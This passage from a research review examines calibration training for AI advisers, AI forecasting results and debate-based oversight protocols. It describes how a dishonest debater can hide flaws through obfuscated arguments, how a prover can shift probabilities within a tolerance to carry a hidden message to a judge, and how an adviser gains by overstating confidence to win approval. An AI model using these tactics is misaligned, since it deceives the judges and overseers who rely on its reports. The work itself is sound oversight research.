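| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | Correctness only | 61.7% | 0.38 | 50.8% | 0.48 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | With Brier penalty | 61.3% | 0.09 | 49.3% | 0.20 |
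| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | Correctness only | 62.7% | 0.36 | 65.5% | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | With Brier penalty | 61.8% | 0.23 | 65.6% | 0.17 |

On familiar kinds of question, the penalty removed much of the false confidence and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also helped on unfamiliar questions, but the average error there was still large, at 17 to 25 points. Damani and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the models could still be highly confident in several answers that contradicted one another.

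The calibration error of 0.03 also makes the first model look slightly better than it was, since stating 62% confidence every time would have reduced the error to zero. That would have given an average Brier penalty of about 0.235. The trained model's penalty was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for correctness training alone. Most of the gain therefore came from no longer claiming near-certainty. A smaller part came from giving lower confidence to answers that were more likely to be wrong, which the model did better than chance (its AUROC was 0.69).

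A seemingly simpler alternative is to leave the adviser unchanged and train a second model to estimate how likely its answers are to be right. On HotpotQA, such a classifier brought the calibration error down to 0.07, and in maths it did as well as the Brier-trained model. On unfamiliar questions it did worse, with errors of 0.24 and 0.33, compared with 0.21 and 0.25 for the Brier-trained models. The results favour scoring the adviser itself mainly on questions that differ from those in training, where a judge most needs help.

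Other groups have since repeated the method, and their results show more clearly that it improves calibration than that it has little effect on accuracy. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on maths problems with and without the Brier penalty. On maths tests that included competition problems, the penalty reduced calibration error from 0.40 to 0.22 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.32 to 0.16 for Qwen3-8B, and from 0.35 to 0.29 for a model based on Llama-8B. Accuracy fell by 2.0, 0.6 and 7.4 percentage points, respectively. On unfamiliar questions, calibration error fell by roughly half or more for all three models.

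*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable results. Its Brier-trained model had a calibration error of only 0.065 on a standard maths test, but 0.321 on problems from a hard 2025 competition and 0.562 on graduate-level science questions. The model answered 37.6% of the science questions correctly and was overconfident throughout, so its average stated confidence must have been about 94%, which is hardly better than one would expect from a model without calibration training.

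Wang and colleagues also found that changing the weight of the Brier penalty traded accuracy against calibration. This is compatible with the derivation, which shows that the best possible behaviour is both accurate and calibrated, but does not show how easily training reaches it. Wang and colleagues think that the penalty adds a noisy second target, which can interfere with learning the first.

### Scoring only the confidence

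One way to avoid that interference is to stop training the answers. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had the model answer first and then treated the answer as fixed. They used the log score to reward only the model's stated confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10. They kept the corresponding probability slightly away from 0 and 1 so that no mistake could bring an infinite penalty.

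Before training on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct mostly gave its confidence as 8 or higher. Training reduced its calibration error from 0.35 to 0.02, while its accuracy stayed at 63.1%. AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, so its stated confidence also became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Four other models, with between 3 and 9 billion parameters, started with calibration errors of 0.28 to 0.53 and ended with 0.03 to 0.15.

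The gains carried over to some new subjects but not others. On medical exam questions, the error of the TriviaQA-trained model fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On commonsense questions it did not fall (0.28 before, 0.29 after), although the model's confidence became somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues' approach protects accuracy, but it no longer rewards the adviser for finding a better answer, so a developer has to train that ability separately. Damani and colleagues tried a Brier version of the same idea on a model that had already learned to answer HotpotQA questions. Its calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.03 when the model learned to answer and to state its confidence together. They suggest that learning either skill may help with the other, or that a model already trained on correctness alone is a poor starting point.

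### Scoring reasoning steps and sets of answers

Work in 2026 has extended scoring beyond a single confidence number given at the end. A judge might also want to know where an argument becomes doubtful or which other answers are plausible.

Wang and colleagues' own method uses confidence measured during the reasoning. They cut each chain of reasoning at several points, had the model answer several times from each point, and took the share of right answers as the chance that the reasoning so far would succeed. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict that share from the model's internal state. They then gave the model a bonus if the probe's confidence was higher at promising points than at unpromising ones.

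Across five maths tests, this method gave a calibration error of 0.091 and an accuracy of 61.8%, compared with 0.189 and 61.0% for the Brier-trained model. On the science questions, where the Brier-trained model did badly, the error was 0.102. But these confidence figures come from the probe, not from the adviser's own reports. If a judge can consult a reliable probe, the adviser's honesty about its confidence matters less, so the method is as much an alternative to honest reporting as an improvement on it.

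Lee and Lee kept the stated confidence and asked the model for a second number, its confidence that its reasoning was sound. They added a penalty to the usual reward, for any gap between the two numbers when the answer is right and for confidence in the reasoning when it is wrong. Compared with the plain Brier penalty, this lowered calibration error on unfamiliar questions in all three of their models, from 0.20, 0.22 and 0.28 to 0.16, 0.17 and 0.19 respectively. It also recovered much of the lost accuracy.

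However, the extra penalties mean that honesty is no longer the best policy. If both have weight *w*, and the adviser picks both numbers to maximise its reward, its best report for the answer is

*p* / (1 + *wp*(1 − *p*)),

which is below *p* whenever the adviser is uncertain. An adviser that believes 60% should say 58.6% if *w* is 0.1, and 48.4% if *w* is 1. Part of the improvement on unfamiliar questions may come from this built-in understatement, which would offset the overconfidence that remains there.

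In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers, each with its own probability. In one medical example, the model gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. The reward was the number of right answers minus the average Brier penalty. A judge who receives such a list can see the alternatives, so the adviser has less scope to mislead by mentioning only its favourite.

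On the medical cases, where several diagnoses could count as correct, the first-listed diagnosis had a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.16 for a model trained to give three answers without the penalty. But listing several diagnoses made the first one less accurate. It was right 43% of the time, while a Brier-trained model that gave only one diagnosis was right 55% of the time.

Two other tests went less well. On a hard version of HotpotQA, fewer than 30% of the lists contained the right answer, but the model still tended to make its three probabilities add up to 100%. The error for its first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model. Puri and colleagues found that the model already did this before training, and that it did not explore enough alternatives during training to stop.

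The remaining test is the closest to the software case, because the model wrote short programs and unit tests checked whether they worked. The Brier penalty only reduced the single-answer model's error from 0.56 to 0.53. Giving three answers brought the error down to 0.37, but the adviser's confidence in its code was still far from its success rate.

### Stakes in a prompt

Instead of training a model, developers could simply tell it that it has something to lose. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had six models answer 100 maths and logic questions, and asked three others to predict which answers would be right. In half the runs, the predictors only said yes or no. In the other half, they started with a million units of play money, staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction, and won or lost that amount. Their instructions were to finish with as much money as possible.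 After each of four rounds, the predictors learned how they had done.

Predictions with stakes were right 81.5% of the time, compared with 79.1% without. With only nine runs in each condition, the difference could easily be chance (*p* = .089). Two of the six models were weak, and a predictor that always expected those two to fail and the other four to succeed would have been right 86% of the time, a larger improvement than the one seen with stakes. The runs with stakes did improve faster, from 75.3% in the first round to 87.2% in the last, while those without went from 79.4% to 82.3%. Todasco interprets the logs as showing that the predictors gradually learned to expect the weaker models to fail.

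The sizes of the stakes were more informative, and a judge who saw only the stakes would have learned a good deal about which predictions to trust. Predictions were right 74% of the time with stakes of up to 1,000, 76% with stakes between 1,001 and 10,000, and 89% with stakes between 10,001 and 40,000. Of the 170 predictions with larger stakes, 168 were right.

The predictors' money grew more than fourfold over the first three rounds. This may explain some of that pattern, because they could afford bigger stakes later, when their predictions were also more accurate. In the runs without stakes, the predictors were not asked for any measure of confidence, so the experiment can't show whether play money works better than asking for a percentage.

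The payoff did not make graded stakes the best policy either. At even odds, each unit staked on a prediction that is correct with probability *p* gains 2*p* − 1 on average. To maximize expected winnings, a predictor would stake the maximum on its surest predictions until its money ran out, and the minimum on the rest. The models spread their stakes more sensibly than that, but the payment rule doesn't explain why.

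A stake described in a prompt works only through what the model already knows and how it responds to instructions, because losing does not change the model. In training, a bad score changes the model so that similar overstatements become less likely. The proof that honesty maximises expected reward predicts a model's behaviour only if something pushes the model towards that maximum.

Damani and colleagues measured the effects of prompting and training separately on HotpotQA. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The Brier-trained model had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip that analysis. On unfamiliar questions, the prompt alone lowered the error from 0.46 to 0.39, and the training alone lowered it to 0.26.

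### Forecasts of real events

Most of these experiments used questions whose answers somebody already knew, but advice often concerns things nobody knows yet. Forecasting is the closest activity in which AI systems regularly give probabilities and are scored on them.

The Brier penalty also works as a training reward for a single adviser. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to forecast real events, using the negative Brier score as the only reward. *FutureWorld* (2026) does the same with live questions, so the model learns from its forecasts once the outcomes are known. The model's forecasts improved over successive days of training.

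*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the gains from outcome training at 5–10% of the Brier score, but warns that prolonged training can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. A likely reason is that a model trained repeatedly on the same past questions can memorise their outcomes. It can then honestly report certainty about those questions, but that certainty is of no use for questions about the future.

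The leading AI forecasters are mostly general-purpose models that developers have equipped with tools for searching, splitting up questions and combining forecasts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several such systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. For the top system, from the company Cassi AI, the test of equal accuracy gave a *p*-value of 0.41. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets. Earlier in the year, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had put AI systems 0.017 Brier points behind and projected parity for November.

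Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Because the humans and the AI systems answered different questions, the institute has to adjust for the difference statistically, and it concedes that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. In the spring, the company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had put the superforecasters' Brier score on market questions at about 0.039, compared with 0.059 for the best AI.

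A contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem, because people and bots forecast the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.935). They had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The near-tie holds only for the best bots, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

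The public Metaculus Cup provides similar evidence. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with one of the competing companies. By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considered AI forecasters at least as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. He counted conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if some other event happened first, among the remaining challenges.

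These results show that the best AI systems can now assign probabilities to open questions about as well as the best people, which answers one possible doubt about scoring AI advisers. They are weaker evidence that scoring makes a system honest, because developers choose and tune forecasting systems for accuracy, and the systems gain nothing by overstating their confidence.

They also cover mostly short-range questions with clear outcomes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking two AI forecasters whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is reassuring, but nobody can score these forecasts for years.

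### What the tests leave out

None of these tests had a judge to persuade. An answer key, a set of unit tests or a later event determined the score, and no one used the stated probability to make a decision. The expected reward, *p*² − (*r* − *p*)², therefore does not depend on what a listener believes.

LACIE, an earlier method that Bani-Harouni and colleagues include for comparison, comes closest to being an exception. It trains a model on how a simulated listener interprets its expressions of confidence. But the training aims to make that interpretation accurate, so the model does not gain by persuading the listener to accept a wrong answer.

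An adviser in use would usually have an incentive to win approval as well as to be accurate, since the people it advises also rate it, keep using it or act on what it recommends. The training results show that a model can learn to state 60% confidence when its reward depends only on how that figure compares with the truth of its answer, but not that it would still do so if stating 95% also won the judge's approval.

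## Scored probabilities inside a debate

Scoring a single adviser, for example with a Brier penalty, requires finding out whether its claim was true, which is impossible when no later test will settle the claim. Several proposals try to avoid this problem by checking a debater's stated probabilities against something the debate itself produces: the debater's own later probabilities, a human judgment of one small piece of the argument, or the judge's final belief.

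### Flaws that neither debater can find

The most developed of these proposals addresses the problem of long arguments. A claim such as "this software change works" may rest on thousands of small facts. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument detailed enough for a person to check can be far too long for an AI system to write out, even when the system can check a short version. In recursive debate, the debaters therefore split the claim into subclaims, choose one, and keep splitting in this way until what remains is small enough for a person to judge.

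This works if the challenger can tell which subclaim is false. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater can prevent that, and called this the obfuscated arguments problem. It had come up in debates between people without anyone introducing it on purpose.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose a very large number is the product of two primes. Both debaters can learn from a quick test that it is not prime, but finding its factors may take far more computing than either of them has. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and asserts of each range that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one assertion is false but has to guess which. The dishonest debater then divides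 the range the opponent picks into ten more. If one assertion in ten is false each time, an opponent who guesses has a one-in-a-million chance of picking the false one in all of the first six rounds.

A judge can't simply distrust arguments of this kind, because an honest debater who used one to argue that a prime number is prime would produce a transcript that looks the same.

### The prover and the estimator

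In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' remedy, one debater, the prover, answers the question and supplies the argument. The other, the estimator, takes the challenger's place and only states probabilities, without being asked to find the flaw. A debate runs as follows.

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator states the probability that the right answer is yes. The prover gets a small opening reward, which is larger on average the more probability the estimator gives to the prover's answer.
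2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. It also splits the claim into subclaims, and an agreed rule determines whether the claim is true from whether the subclaims are.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from those probabilities picks one combination, and the rule turns it into a result for the claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. A prover that said "too low" receives the result minus the estimator's earlier probability. A prover that said "too high" receives the earlier probability minus the result. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.
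5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with the estimator's probability for that subclaim. The stakes are higher in each round.
6. In the last round, a human judgment of the remaining claim takes the place of the random draw.

Only the estimator's probabilities count here. Until the last round, the prover's bets test whether the estimator's probabilities for the parts of a claim are consistent with its probability for the whole claim. A human judges only once, at the end, on a narrow claim.

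### Why the bets need an able opponent

Suppose that a claim is true with probability 0.7 and the estimator says 0.9. A prover that bets on "too high" loses 0.1 if the claim is true and gains 0.9 if it is false, which averages

0.7 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.2.

A bet on "too low" would lose 0.2 on average. If the estimator had said 0.7, both bets would average zero.

Let *p* be the true probability and *r* the estimator's report, and let *b* be 1 for a bet on "too low" and −1 for "too high". The prover's expected gain is *b*(*p* − *r*). A prover that always picks the right direction gains, on average, the distance between *p* and *r*, so the estimator does best to report *p*.

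The estimator's incentive to be accurate depends entirely on the prover's skill. If the prover always said "too high", the estimator's expected loss would be *r* − *p*, and it would do best to report zero whatever it believed. If the prover bet at random, every report would have the same expected loss. If the prover picks the right direction 75% of the time, an error of 0.2 gives the estimator an expected loss of 0.1, half what it would lose to a perfect prover. A Brier penalty for the same error would be 0.04 and would not require an opponent, but calculating it would require knowing the truth.

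The prover must also know as much as the estimator. Suppose the estimator believes that a claim is 60% likely and knows that the prover believes 80%. If the estimator honestly reports 60%, the prover bets that the report is too low, and the estimator expects to break even. If it reports 79%, the prover makes the same bet, and the estimator expects to win 0.19. The estimator therefore does best by overstating the probability, reporting a number just below the prover's mistaken belief.

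A prover much stronger than the estimator is also a problem. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which summarizes the protocol's first version, Irving says that such a prover could find arguments that the estimator can't defend itself against. He expects the method to work only if the debaters are the same model or similar ones and the estimator can see what the prover sees.

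### Why a hidden flaw stops paying

In the prime number debate, the estimator can now win without finding a factor. It says that the number has no chance of being prime and that exactly one of the ten assertions is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. If we assume for simplicity that this is right, each assertion has a 90% chance of being true. A prover that picks one and bets that the 90% estimate is too low gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so it averages zero. It could do better only if it knew which assertion was false.

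This is why the estimator has to give probabilities for combinations of subclaims. If it gave each assertion a 90% probability and treated them as independent, it would imply a 35% chance that all ten were true. That would contradict the zero probability it gives to the number being prime, and the prover could win 0.35 on average by betting on the contradiction.

Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that the function has bugs without being able to point to any. Under these rules, the reviewer can give low probabilities to the claims that the parts work. A programmer who has thorough tests can gain by calling one of those probabilities too low, but a programmer who doesn't know where the bugs are can't.

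### The price for honest provers

Unfortunately, a dishonest estimator can defend itself in the same way against an honest argument. Suppose a claim and the ten subclaims it depends on are all true. The estimator can say that the claim is certainly false because exactly one subclaim is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. It is then completely wrong about the claim but only ten percentage points off on each subclaim, so the prover has little to gain by betting on any of them.

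Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the prover's argument to be stable, so that small errors about the subclaims cannot overturn the conclusion. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of being misjudged, the conclusion has a probability of at most *ρε* of being wrong. A lower *ρ* means a more stable argument. For a chain of ten subclaims that must all be true, *ρ* is 10.

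Their example of a sturdier argument concerns a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. The claim is that a majority of studies support the drug. To overturn it, a quarter of the favourable studies (a sixth of all the studies) would have to be wrong. An estimator that denies the majority while misstating each study as little as possible will spread the error evenly across the favourable studies, but it must still give each one a 25% chance of being wrong. An error of 0.25 per study thus produces an error of 1 in the conclusion, so *ρ* is 4.

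It is unclear how many useful arguments are like this. Barnes, commenting on the 2025 version, wrote that the result should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and Irving agreed. Barnes also pointed out that the version's definition of stability excluded any argument in which errors can build up, such as a proof that needs every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to proof-checking software and using their protocol for looser kinds of evidence. That seems sensible, but stable arguments of the looser kind usually need several independent pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent.

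### What the theorems guarantee

The protocol's main theorem has two halves. *Completeness* means that honesty pays the prover. If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable, it earns at least

1/*ρ*^(*d*+1)

on average, where *d* is the number of times the debate splits a claim. This holds against every estimator, however powerful. *Soundness* means that dishonesty pays less. For any strategy the prover adopts, there is an estimator that holds its average reward to

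(share of questions answered correctly)/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*,

where *η* is a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more computing. A prover that answers half the questions correctly can therefore earn only about half as much as one that answers them all correctly.

Completeness holds because the stakes rise each round. Suppose *ρ* is 4 and a dishonest estimator is off by 0.8 on the main claim. It can keep its estimates consistent if it is off by 0.2 on each subclaim, and by 0.05 on each claim one level further down. But the stakes quadruple each round, so the estimator loses as much for being off by 0.05 in the third round as for being off by 0.8 in the first, and it can't reduce the loss by putting it off.

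For soundness, the proof constructs a suitable estimator by repeated correction. The procedure starts with equal probabilities for everything and adjusts them each time there is a way the prover could tell them from the truth, until no such way is left. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run this procedure, because each correction requires knowing the truth. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists and limits how large it has to be, but training would still have to find it.

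Soundness doesn't depend on stability. If the honest argument is unstable, the prover loses and the user goes without a correct answer, which is safer than accepting a false one.

The size of the estimator in the proof grows in proportion to *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each split. With ten subclaims, the exponential part alone is about a billion. This is an upper limit, and a much smaller trained model might suffice, but the proof does not show that an estimator of practical size could handle a claim split into 99 studies at once.

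Stability reduces the number of debates needed for training. In ordinary recursive debate, a challenger that picks subclaims at random needs about *q*^*d* debates to find a single hidden flaw, whereas the new protocol gives a useful training signal after roughly *ρ*^*d*. With ten subclaims per split, three splits and a *ρ* of 4, that is 64 debates instead of 1,000.

These are the terms of the corrected paper of July 2026. The first version defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others), which made its main theorem wrong. The corrected definition limits the error in each subclaim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined the original authors, found and repaired the mistake. The large exponential overhead comes from having to represent every combination of answers.

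The guarantee also assumes that the prover settles on a strategy and the estimator then adapts to it, an arrangement that game theorists call a Stackelberg equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to update the estimator several times for each update to the prover during training. They report no experiments with language models, so it is unknown whether training would produce an estimator that performs well against the prover.

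### Later protocols

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026 by four of the same researchers, presents a protocol for the same class of problems that doesn't use stated probabilities. The prover labels every subclaim true or false. If the argument is less stable than an agreed limit *ρ* allows, the opponent can demonstrate this and win at once. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with more weight on those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues from there. At the lowest level of subclaims, a human decides whether the prover's label was right.

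Suppose the truth of a claim depends on whether a majority of 99 published papers support it, and the prover labels 66 of them as supporting it. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 labels must be wrong, so checking one of them at random finds a wrong label at least a quarter of the time. If the prover labels only 50 papers as supporting the claim, a single wrong label would overturn it, and a random check might find that label only one time in 50. The opponent would then object that the argument is too sensitive.

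With three splits and a *ρ* of 4, each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, so about 190 runs give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. An honest prover with a stable argument never loses a run if the human judgments are correct, so one loss is enough to reject a claim.

The new guarantee is stronger because it holds for each question, not just on average, and because honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best policy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can work with substantially fewer than *ρ*^*d* human judgments if it can only ask the judge questions.

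This weakens the case for scored probabilities as an answer to hidden flaws, since random checks address the same problem with a simpler protocol and a better guarantee. But the new protocol produces only a true or false answer. A debater that thinks a software change is 60% likely to work can't say so, and has to argue for a definite claim instead, such as that most similar changes have worked in the past.

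An older protocol, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published in 2024, does let the prover state probabilities. People may answer the same yes-or-no question differently, so at each step of the argument the prover states the probability that the next answer will be yes. A random draw with that probability then supplies the answer. The opponent may stop the debate and dispute any of these probabilities. The judge then collects fresh human judgments on that step and rejects the prover's figure if it is off by more than a fixed tolerance.

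*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) shows that a prover can use the tolerance to shift its probabilities in a direction of its choice. In the least demanding case the paper allows, the tolerance is a sixth of a percentage point, and the judge needs about 20 million sampled judgments to settle one dispute. Even then, the prover can shift every probability by up to a twenty-fourth of a percentage point and win almost as often as before.

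Over many steps, such shifts can carry a message. In Holland and colleagues' example, a prover correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe while subtly steering the judge towards blaming neglected maintenance. The information the shifts convey grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift's size, until the judge has learned all there is to learn.

A Brier penalty would grow in the same proportion, because a shift of *Δ* adds *Δ*² to the penalty at each step. A tolerance imposes no penalty until the prover exceeds it. Holland and colleagues doubt that penalties would be enough, because a prover may value the message more than avoiding the penalty. They propose instead letting the opponent challenge the prover's average error over a run of recent steps. Longer runs reveal smaller steady biases, but a run must have at least 256 steps for their guarantee to cover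 the shifts that the original rule lets through. In that case, an unbiased prover with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, and one with a steady bias wins less than 1% of the time. Errors that alternated between too high and too low would cancel out in the average and go undetected.

### Forecasting the judge

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* trains one model, the forecaster, to predict the probability that a human judge will finally assign to an answer. A second model, the adversary, writes an argument meant to move that prediction as far as possible. The forecaster then predicts again, and the two continue until the prediction stops changing. The judge reads all the arguments and states a final probability, and training moves the forecaster's predictions closer to it. After training, the developers discard the adversary and use the forecaster to answer questions.

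The name comes from an analogy with a prediction market. The forecaster is like a dealer who quotes a price, and the adversary is like a trader who can change what the asset is worth. If the price is stable despite such a trader, nothing the trader could do would change it much. Likewise, a stable forecast would mean that no further argument would change the judge's mind. Ideally, the forecaster would learn to state immediately what the judge would believe after hearing every argument, so that nobody would need to hear them.

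In the software case, the forecaster might start at 60%. The adversary points out that the change comes with many tests, and the forecast rises to 85%. It then points out that none of the tests touches the database, and the forecast falls to 55%. The adversary gains from both moves and has no stake in which side is right.

Hubinger stresses that both models must optimize only for the current step. If they planned ahead, the adversary could release its information in small pieces to collect more reward, and the forecaster might make self-fulfilling predictions. He considers this short-sightedness easier to verify than the kind ordinary debate requires, which allows a debater to plan within a debate but not beyond it.

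A reader commenting on the proposal objects that market making demands more of the judge than debate does. Suppose the question is the sum of a thousand numbers and the judge can add only two at a time. In debate, the two sides can narrow their disagreement to one addition in about ten steps. In market making, the judge has to reach the right total from the arguments, which takes about a thousand of them unless the judge can trust the forecaster's answers to smaller sums.

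Training also might not converge. Once the forecaster gives the right prediction from the start, the adversary earns nothing. It could do better by varying its arguments at random, so that the forecaster can't know which ones the judge will read.

### A test with language models

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified form of market making on 16 language models, using five sets of questions on facts, common sense and ethics. The same model played both forecaster and adversary. The forecaster stated a claim, its reasons and a probability. The adversary then wrote one sentence to move that probability as far as possible, and was told not to make anything up. The exchange ended when the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another, or after ten rounds.

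The researchers compared the accuracy of each model's last answer with that of its first. Averaged by family, the Qwen models gained 6 to 10 percentage points on every set of questions. The GPT and Llama models gained 0.7 to 5 points on four of the five sets and lost about a point on the fifth, which concerned justice. Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set and fell in the other 22. The largest gain was 20 points, for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on the justice questions. OpenAI's two open-weight reasoning models became less accurate in eight of their ten comparisons.

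The gains suggest that many models benefit from having to answer objections, but they are weak evidence for market making. The test had no human judge, so no model forecast anyone's final belief. The forecaster gave its own opinion, and the researchers marked it against an answer key. The models weren't trained either, so they weren't rewarded for their probabilities. A model might also have improved just by thinking again, and comparing its first and last answers can't rule that out. The stopping rule was also loose. It would count probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 as settled, even though they had crossed from one answer to the other and were still rising.

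| Protocol | Who states a probability | What the probability is checked against |
|---|---|---|
| Prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | The estimator, for the claim and its subclaims | The estimator's probabilities in the next round, and finally a human judgment of one narrow claim |
| Debate with random checks (Li and colleagues) | Nobody | Nothing; a human judgment tests one true-or-false label |
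| Debate with variable judgments (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) | The prover, at each step | Fresh human judgments of a disputed step, within a tolerance |
| Market making (Hubinger) | The forecaster | The judge's final belief |
| Language-model test (Gho and colleagues) | The forecaster, about its own answer | An answer key, for measurement only |

### Truth or predictable error

Whether a forecaster of the judge learns the truth depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. Let *J* be the judge's final belief, which may vary from one occasion to the next, and let *m* be the forecast. Under a squared penalty, the forecaster's expected loss is

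(*m* − average of *J*)² + variance of *J*.

The forecaster can't affect the second term if the judge never sees its forecast, so its best forecast is the judge's average final belief.

The forecaster averages out the judge's random errors but reproduces predictable ones in full. Suppose a software change is 60% likely to work, and an erratic judge ends at 40% half the time and at 80% the other half. The forecaster will say 60%, which is more accurate than either of the judge's estimates. But if neat code impresses the judge too much, so that the judge ends at 80% or 100% equally often, the forecaster will say 90%.

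The adversary is supposed to remove predictable errors from the judge's forecast. If some argument would lower the forecast from 90% to 60%, the adversary gains 30 points by making it. But if the judge still trusts neat code after hearing every objection to it, no argument will move the forecast from 90%. Hubinger acknowledges that a judge may find false arguments more convincing than true ones. He hopes cross-examination will help by letting the adversary question earlier copies of itself and expose their lies. That could deal with false statements, but it would not correct a judge who gives true statements the wrong weight.

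Judges in existing debates make predictable errors. In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, the judges were overconfident when they felt most certain, even though each had heard both sides. A forecaster that predicted those judges perfectly would be overconfident in the same cases.

Prover-estimator debate is vulnerable to the same problem in its last round. In the discussion of the 2025 version, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people always rated gloomily worded claims as improbable. Irving replied that such a systematic bias can defeat the method however well the debaters play. The judge faces a much narrower question than in market making, which should leave less room for error. But the prover writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue, so it can lead the debate to a claim that the judge is likely to get wrong. An estimator that expects this will protect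 itself by stating the probability that the judge will say yes, which is the same forecast that market making explicitly requires.

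## The objection that the scored report also wins approval

Unlike the advisers in the single-adviser experiments, an adviser in use has a judge to persuade, and the judge usually hears the same number that is scored. In the software case, suppose the judge adopts whatever probability the adviser states. The adviser receives the debaters' log reward for the judge's belief, minus a Brier penalty once the tests have run. If the adviser believes the probability is 60%, its best report is 100% when the reward and penalty have equal weight, 70% when the penalty counts ten times as much, and 61% when it counts a hundred times as much. A heavier penalty brings the report closer to the adviser's belief, but no finite weight makes them equal.

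The Brier score is strictly proper, but the sum of a Brier score and a reward for approval is not. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove this for any strictly proper score and any smooth extra reward that depends on the report but not on the outcome. The sum stays strictly proper only if the extra reward is the same for every report. This is because the score barely penalises small overstatements. Under the Brier score, overstating by one percentage point worsens the expected score by 0.0001, and overstating by ten points worsens it by a hundred times as much. The gain in approval from a small overstatement is roughly proportional to its size, so a small enough overstatement always leaves the adviser better off overall.

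### An expert with a stake in the decision

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies an expert who receives a score and also cares what the listener does with the forecast. In its example, a mayor must choose between holding a ceremony in the town park and hiring a banquet hall. She asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain and will hire the hall if it is high enough. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets some satisfaction, or a small kickback, if the mayor hires it.

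Suppose the mayor's threshold is 40%, the forecaster believes 30%, and the booking is worth 0.09 to the forecaster on the Brier scale. Reporting 40% worsens the forecaster's expected score by 0.01 but secures the booking, so the forecaster overstates the chance of rain and the mayor hires a hall she would not have wanted at 30%.

Boutilier's remedy is a compensation rule, under which the mayor pays the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from her decision. Here she deducts 0.09 whenever she hires the hall, so the forecaster gains nothing on balance from the booking and 30% is the best report again. Boutilier proves that only payments of this form make honesty optimal for such an expert. The mayor can keep her threshold secret if she promises to deduct whatever the forecaster gains from the decision, whichever one she makes.

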